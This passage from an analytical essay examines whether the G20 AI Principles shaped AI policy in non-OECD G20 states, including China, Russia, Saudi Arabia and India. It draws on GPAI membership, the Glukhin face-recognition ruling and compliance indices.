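The OECD's privacy guidelines are an encouraging precedent, but they spread slowly. They reached governments outside the OECD partly through Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum that includes China, Indonesia and Russia and whose 2004 privacy framework drew on them. China passed a comprehensive data protection law only in 2021, and India in 2023. By then both had a newer and stronger model in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which binds foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Okolo and Raji credit the regulation's global acceptance to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond Europe. The OECD supplied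 much of the early vocabulary of privacy law, but countries had stronger reasons to legislate once a large market made the rules binding.

The OECD's corporate governance principles spread for a different reason. Companies that want foreign capital have to satisfy investors, who can sell their shares if they distrust the management. The World Bank also assesses countries against these principles and publishes many of the results. A government that ignores the principles may therefore make it more expensive for its companies to raise money.

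AI resembles privacy in that companies sell the same systems in many countries and would rather not build a separate version for each. But the G20 AI Principles have no counterpart to the investor who sells or the World Bank's assessors. AI also changes faster than the earlier subjects did. The OECD first revised its privacy guidelines in 2013, after 33 years, but had to revise its AI text within five. If the OECD keeps changing its text and the G20 does not, the two will have less wording in common over time.

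Governments also disagreed from the start about what should follow. Canada and France wanted an international body for AI modelled on the United Nations' climate panel, according to Science|Business, while a US State Department official saw no need for a treaty and preferred to continue at the OECD. Since this disagreement was among OECD members, the states outside the OECD were hardly the main obstacle to a stronger regime. Mona Nemer, Canada's chief science adviser, called agreement on the G20 principles "the first step" and expected implementation to be the difficult part.

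### The G20 as an audience in 2026

A critic made the argument about membership again when the United States promoted the Carolina Principles. *"卡罗来纳原则"藏着美国利己盘算* (Global Times, 2026), whose title accuses Washington of self-interest, was written by an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai for a Chinese state-run newspaper. The scholar wrote that the G20, unlike the G7, includes China, India and Brazil as well as America's allies. By presenting its preference for light regulation there, the scholar argued, the United States could win wider acceptance for it and see how different governments reacted. It could then use what it learned in bilateral deals, in work on technical standards and in selling American chips, cloud services and AI models as a package.

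Japan had followed a similar strategy in 2019, when it used its position as chair to take a text that suited it to the widest group of major economies it could reach. The Fudan scholar saw a danger in this for developing countries. Light rules might make foreign AI easier to adopt at first, but a country that rents its computing power and models from abroad does not gain the ability to build them, and may become more dependent.

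The article explains American interests better than American motives. The White House had already ordered officials to promote the export of American AI technology, standards and governance models, which fits the scholar's account. But the United States received the G20 presidency by rotation, and any host would have used it to promote its own ideas. Washington also had not always valued the forum's broad membership. It stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and declined to join the leaders' declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

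## What the endorsing states did afterwards

All eight G20 states outside the OECD have issued AI policies or rules since 2019, but there is little evidence that the G20 text caused any of them. A government could cite the principles, join the OECD's instruments, or change its law and practice, and none of these steps required another. China's president cited the principles and his government wrote binding rules for AI, but China did not join the OECD's instruments. Saudi Arabia did join them, but only after it had issued most of the policies it now presents as evidence of good governance.

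Besides adhering to the Recommendation, governments can join the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which brings officials and experts together to work on AI policy. Fifteen founding members launched it in 2020, and it merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024. It now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. To join, a country must adhere to the Recommendation, show that it promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to supply experts. It must also pay €20,000 a year and get the consent of the existing members.

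| | OECD Recommendation | GPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Adherent since May 2019 | Member |
| Brazil | Adherent since May 2019 | Member |
| Saudi Arabia | Adherent since June 2025 | Member since February 2026 |
| India | No known adherence | Founding member, 2020 |
| China, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa | No known adherence | Not members |

### China

At the G20's online summit in November 2020, Xi Jinping proposed a meeting on AI "to advance the G20 AI Principles" and to guide the technology's healthy development, according to *Xi Jinping Attends Session I of 15th G20 Leaders' Summit* (2020), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He gave no date beyond "in due course", and there is no sign that the G20 held the meeting. In the same speech he called for a stronger international system centred on the United Nations.

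China's later diplomacy on AI mostly took place at the UN and in forums that China itself had set up. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries in China's overseas investment programme. At talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials said the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. That July the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Raina and Batra (2024) list these steps in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, which they compiled with the G20 Research Group. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China has a vote in the General Assembly but not on the OECD's text, which helps explain its preference.

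China has no single AI law. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a mixture of national plans, rules for particular uses of AI, technical standards and existing laws on matters such as data protection. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to tell users that an algorithm is choosing what they see and to let them switch it off. This requirement resembles the G20's transparency principle but is stronger because it is law. The 2023 rules on generative AI, however, require services to uphold "core socialist values", which is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of freedom among the values in clause 1.2. The generative AI rules cite China's own laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy as their basis and do not mention the G20. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes the Chinese model as a balance between development and security rather than a purely rights-based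 one.

### Russia

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019, four months after the endorsement. The strategy's principles of security, transparency and protecting human rights and freedoms have counterparts in the G20 text, but its principle of technological sovereignty does not. A voluntary ethics code followed in 2021. More than 900 organisations had signed it by 2025, including government bodies and over 50 international companies, according to *From Principles to Practice*, a promotional article from a Russian digital forum. The number of signatures is evidence that the code is popular with organisations, but not that any of them changed a system because of it.

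The OECD ended Russia's membership talks in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and suspended the country from its committees the next month. Russia is therefore unlikely to adhere to the Recommendation for now. Some Russian experts still treated the OECD's principles as a reference. Abramova, Ryzhkova and Tserekh proposed an index of AI ethics compatible with them in *AI Ethics Assessment at National and International Levels* (2022). All three worked at a university belonging to the Russian foreign ministry, but their paper is not government policy.

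### A face recognition case in Moscow

On 23 August 2019, less than three months after Russia endorsed the principles, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester, Konstantin Kotov. Police found pictures of the protest on Telegram, a messaging service. A week later officers stopped Glukhin in the metro and, by his account, told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for holding a one-person demonstration without giving notice.

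In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It considered this use of face recognition against a peaceful protester incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. The judges applied the European Convention on Human Rights, not the G20 text, but clause 1.2 of the G20 text deals with the same subjects. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology, so Glukhin could not prove directly that they had used it. The court inferred that they had from the speed of the identification and from similar cases.

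The Russian authorities replied that the police had acted under domestic law, much as the government in the hypothetical railway station case would. The court found that the law set too few limits on face recognition and offered too few safeguards. The ruling had little effect in Russia. The country had left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organisation, in March 2022 and had since passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments.

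### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has moved closer to the OECD than any other newcomer to the principles. The two worked together on the policy examples of 2020 and later launched an Arabic-language observatory on responsible AI. In June 2025 Saudi Arabia joined the OECD Recommendation on AI, becoming one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). By joining, it also accepted the OECD's 2024 revisions.

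The newspaper also reports that by that date the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority had published guidelines on generative AI for officials and for the public, guidelines on deepfakes, and a framework for adopting AI. Saudi Arabia also had a personal data law, first adopted in 2021. All of this came before adherence, so joining the Recommendation cannot have caused it, although the wish to join may have encouraged some of the later guidelines.

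Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026. New members must be adherents to the Recommendation, so Saudi Arabia may have adhered when it did in order to join GPAI. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026) reports that the Saudi Press Agency expected membership to give the country a part in shaping international standards and make it more attractive to investors. The existing members, most of them democracies, had to accept that Saudi Arabia promoted AI grounded in human rights. They seem to have applied that condition loosely, given that Saudi courts have imposed long prison sentences for social media posts.

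### India

India helped to found GPAI in 2020 and chaired it when ministers agreed in New Delhi to merge it with the OECD's AI work. In the summit declaration of July 2024, the ministers reaffirmed "our collective commitment to the OECD Recommendation" (GPAI, 2024). This was a group statement, and India does not appear to have adhered to the Recommendation in its own name. The OECD (2024) listed eight non-member adherents as of December 2023: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. There is no sign that India has joined them since.

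India has little practical reason to adhere to the OECD Recommendation. New members must adhere to join GPAI, but India is already a member, and the New Delhi declaration gave all members an equal part in decisions whether or not they belong to the OECD. India therefore helps to direct work based on the Recommendation without adhering to it.

In November 2025 India's technology ministry published AI governance guidelines built on seven principles, including fairness, accountability and systems that people can understand. Much of this overlaps with the G20 text, but the ministry took the principles from a committee of India's central bank. One of them, "innovation over restraint", is closer in tone to the 2026 Carolina Principles than to the 2019 G20 text. The ministry also concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being.

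### Brazil, Argentina, Indonesia and South Africa

Brazil has the clearest link between the principles and a national policy. Its AI strategy of April 2021 expressly builds on the OECD's five principles. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would ban some uses of AI and give people the right to an explanation and to challenge automated decisions. *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026), a May presentation by the director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists five countries with major new AI laws, and Brazil is not among them.

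Argentina, also an adherent, issued non-binding recommendations on trustworthy AI for its public sector in 2023, and Indonesia issued a non-binding circular on AI ethics the same year. According to Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, Indonesia has also completed UNESCO's readiness assessment, a review of whether a country is equipped to adopt AI ethically. It is now negotiating to join the OECD, which will require it to take a position on the Recommendation. South Africa published a national policy framework in 2024 and, during its G20 presidency in 2025, set up a task force on AI and data governance whose plans included training for African women, as CAIDP reported.

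### What the scores measure

The G20 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, graded members on a pledge from the 2023 New Delhi summit to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". All 19 countries, including China and Russia, and the European Union received the top score of +1.

In Raina and Batra's report, a member earned full marks by taking some action to promote co-operation and some action to further discussions on governance. A member that only promoted co-operation scored 0, and one that did neither scored −1. The action did not have to be new, and a verbal affirmation could count. China's entry cites meetings between Xi and President Biden, attendance at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and an offer to support research visits by 50 Serbian scientists. It also cites two resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted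 by consensus. The analysts credited Brazil and Canada with the same two resolutions, so this evidence does little to distinguish one government from another.

The perfect scores are believable because governments pledged to hold discussions and did so, but the scores have little to do with the 2019 principles. China's entry does not mention how its police or companies use AI.

CAIDP's index is more relevant to the question because its 2026 edition, which rates 90 countries on 12 metrics, scores endorsing the OECD principles separately from implementing them. Other metrics cover public participation in policy, algorithmic transparency, an independent agency for AI, and support for other international texts. In an online version of the 2022 edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, each country gets "yes", "partially" or "no" on each metric.

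In 2026 China, Russia and India were in Tier IV, the second lowest of five, according to Rotenberg. The United States, an original adherent, fell to Tier III. These placings suggest that endorsement alone is not enough for a good rating. But a tier combines all 12 metrics, so it does not show how well a country implements the principles. India shares a tier with China despite having a very different political system and a seat in GPAI. CAIDP also campaigns for some of the things it measures, such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and a government may stay out of that treaty for reasons unrelated to the G20 text.

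A Chinese index published by a research centre in July 2026 ranked China second in the world for AI governance, behind the United States, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The centre praised China for balanced growth and for sharing AI's benefits globally, whereas CAIDP assesses alignment with democratic values. The two indices give very different results mainly because they define good governance differently.

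Counting policies also has problems. National officials supply the entries in the OECD's database, which held 1,020 AI initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. The Canadian think tank CIGI excluded blank entries and duplicates, including one of Argentina's national AI plan, from its table *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*. The Saudi Gazette reported that Saudi Arabia ranked third in the world in the OECD's policy observatory. If that ranking reflects the number of policies, it measures how much a government has published. The Global Center on AI Governance warned that laws and commitments were spreading faster than the institutions needed to enforce them, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which announced a separate index of 135 countries.

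### Whether the endorsement caused any of this

Many of the policies were under way before the G20 ministers met in Tsukuba in June 2019. China's national AI plan of 2017 had called for laws and ethical norms, and India's government think tank published an AI strategy in 2018. Vladimir Putin ordered work on Russia's strategy early in 2019. The endorsement may still have affected the wording of later policies.

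The endorsing states had other reasons to regulate AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew governments' attention to generative AI, and China issued rules on it the following summer. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation uses much of the same vocabulary as the G20 text, so a phrase such as "human-centred" in a national policy could have come from either, or from neither. Countries that never endorsed the principles also wrote rules. Vietnam, which belongs to neither the G20 nor the OECD, is on Rotenberg's list of countries with major new AI laws.

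CAIDP has taken the opposite view. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* found that, of hundreds of ethical frameworks, only the "OECD/G20 Principles" had significantly shaped what national governments did. It also said that over 50 governments had formally endorsed them. The Recommendation had only 46 adherents even at the end of 2023, so the figure of over 50 must include states that had agreed only to the G20 text. Combining the two groups makes the claim about influence hard to test for China or Russia, because the principles could have influenced only the adherents.

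There is good evidence that the principles influenced some adherents. The OECD's 2024 review reports that South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Turkey built their AI strategies or governance frameworks on the principles, and that Israel's and the United Kingdom's reflect them. The review's summary names none of the eight G20 states outside the OECD as an example. This is unsurprising for the six newcomers, since the review was about adherents and none of them was one at the time. Brazil could have been named because of its 2021 strategy, but that would have been evidence of the OECD text's influence rather than the G20's.
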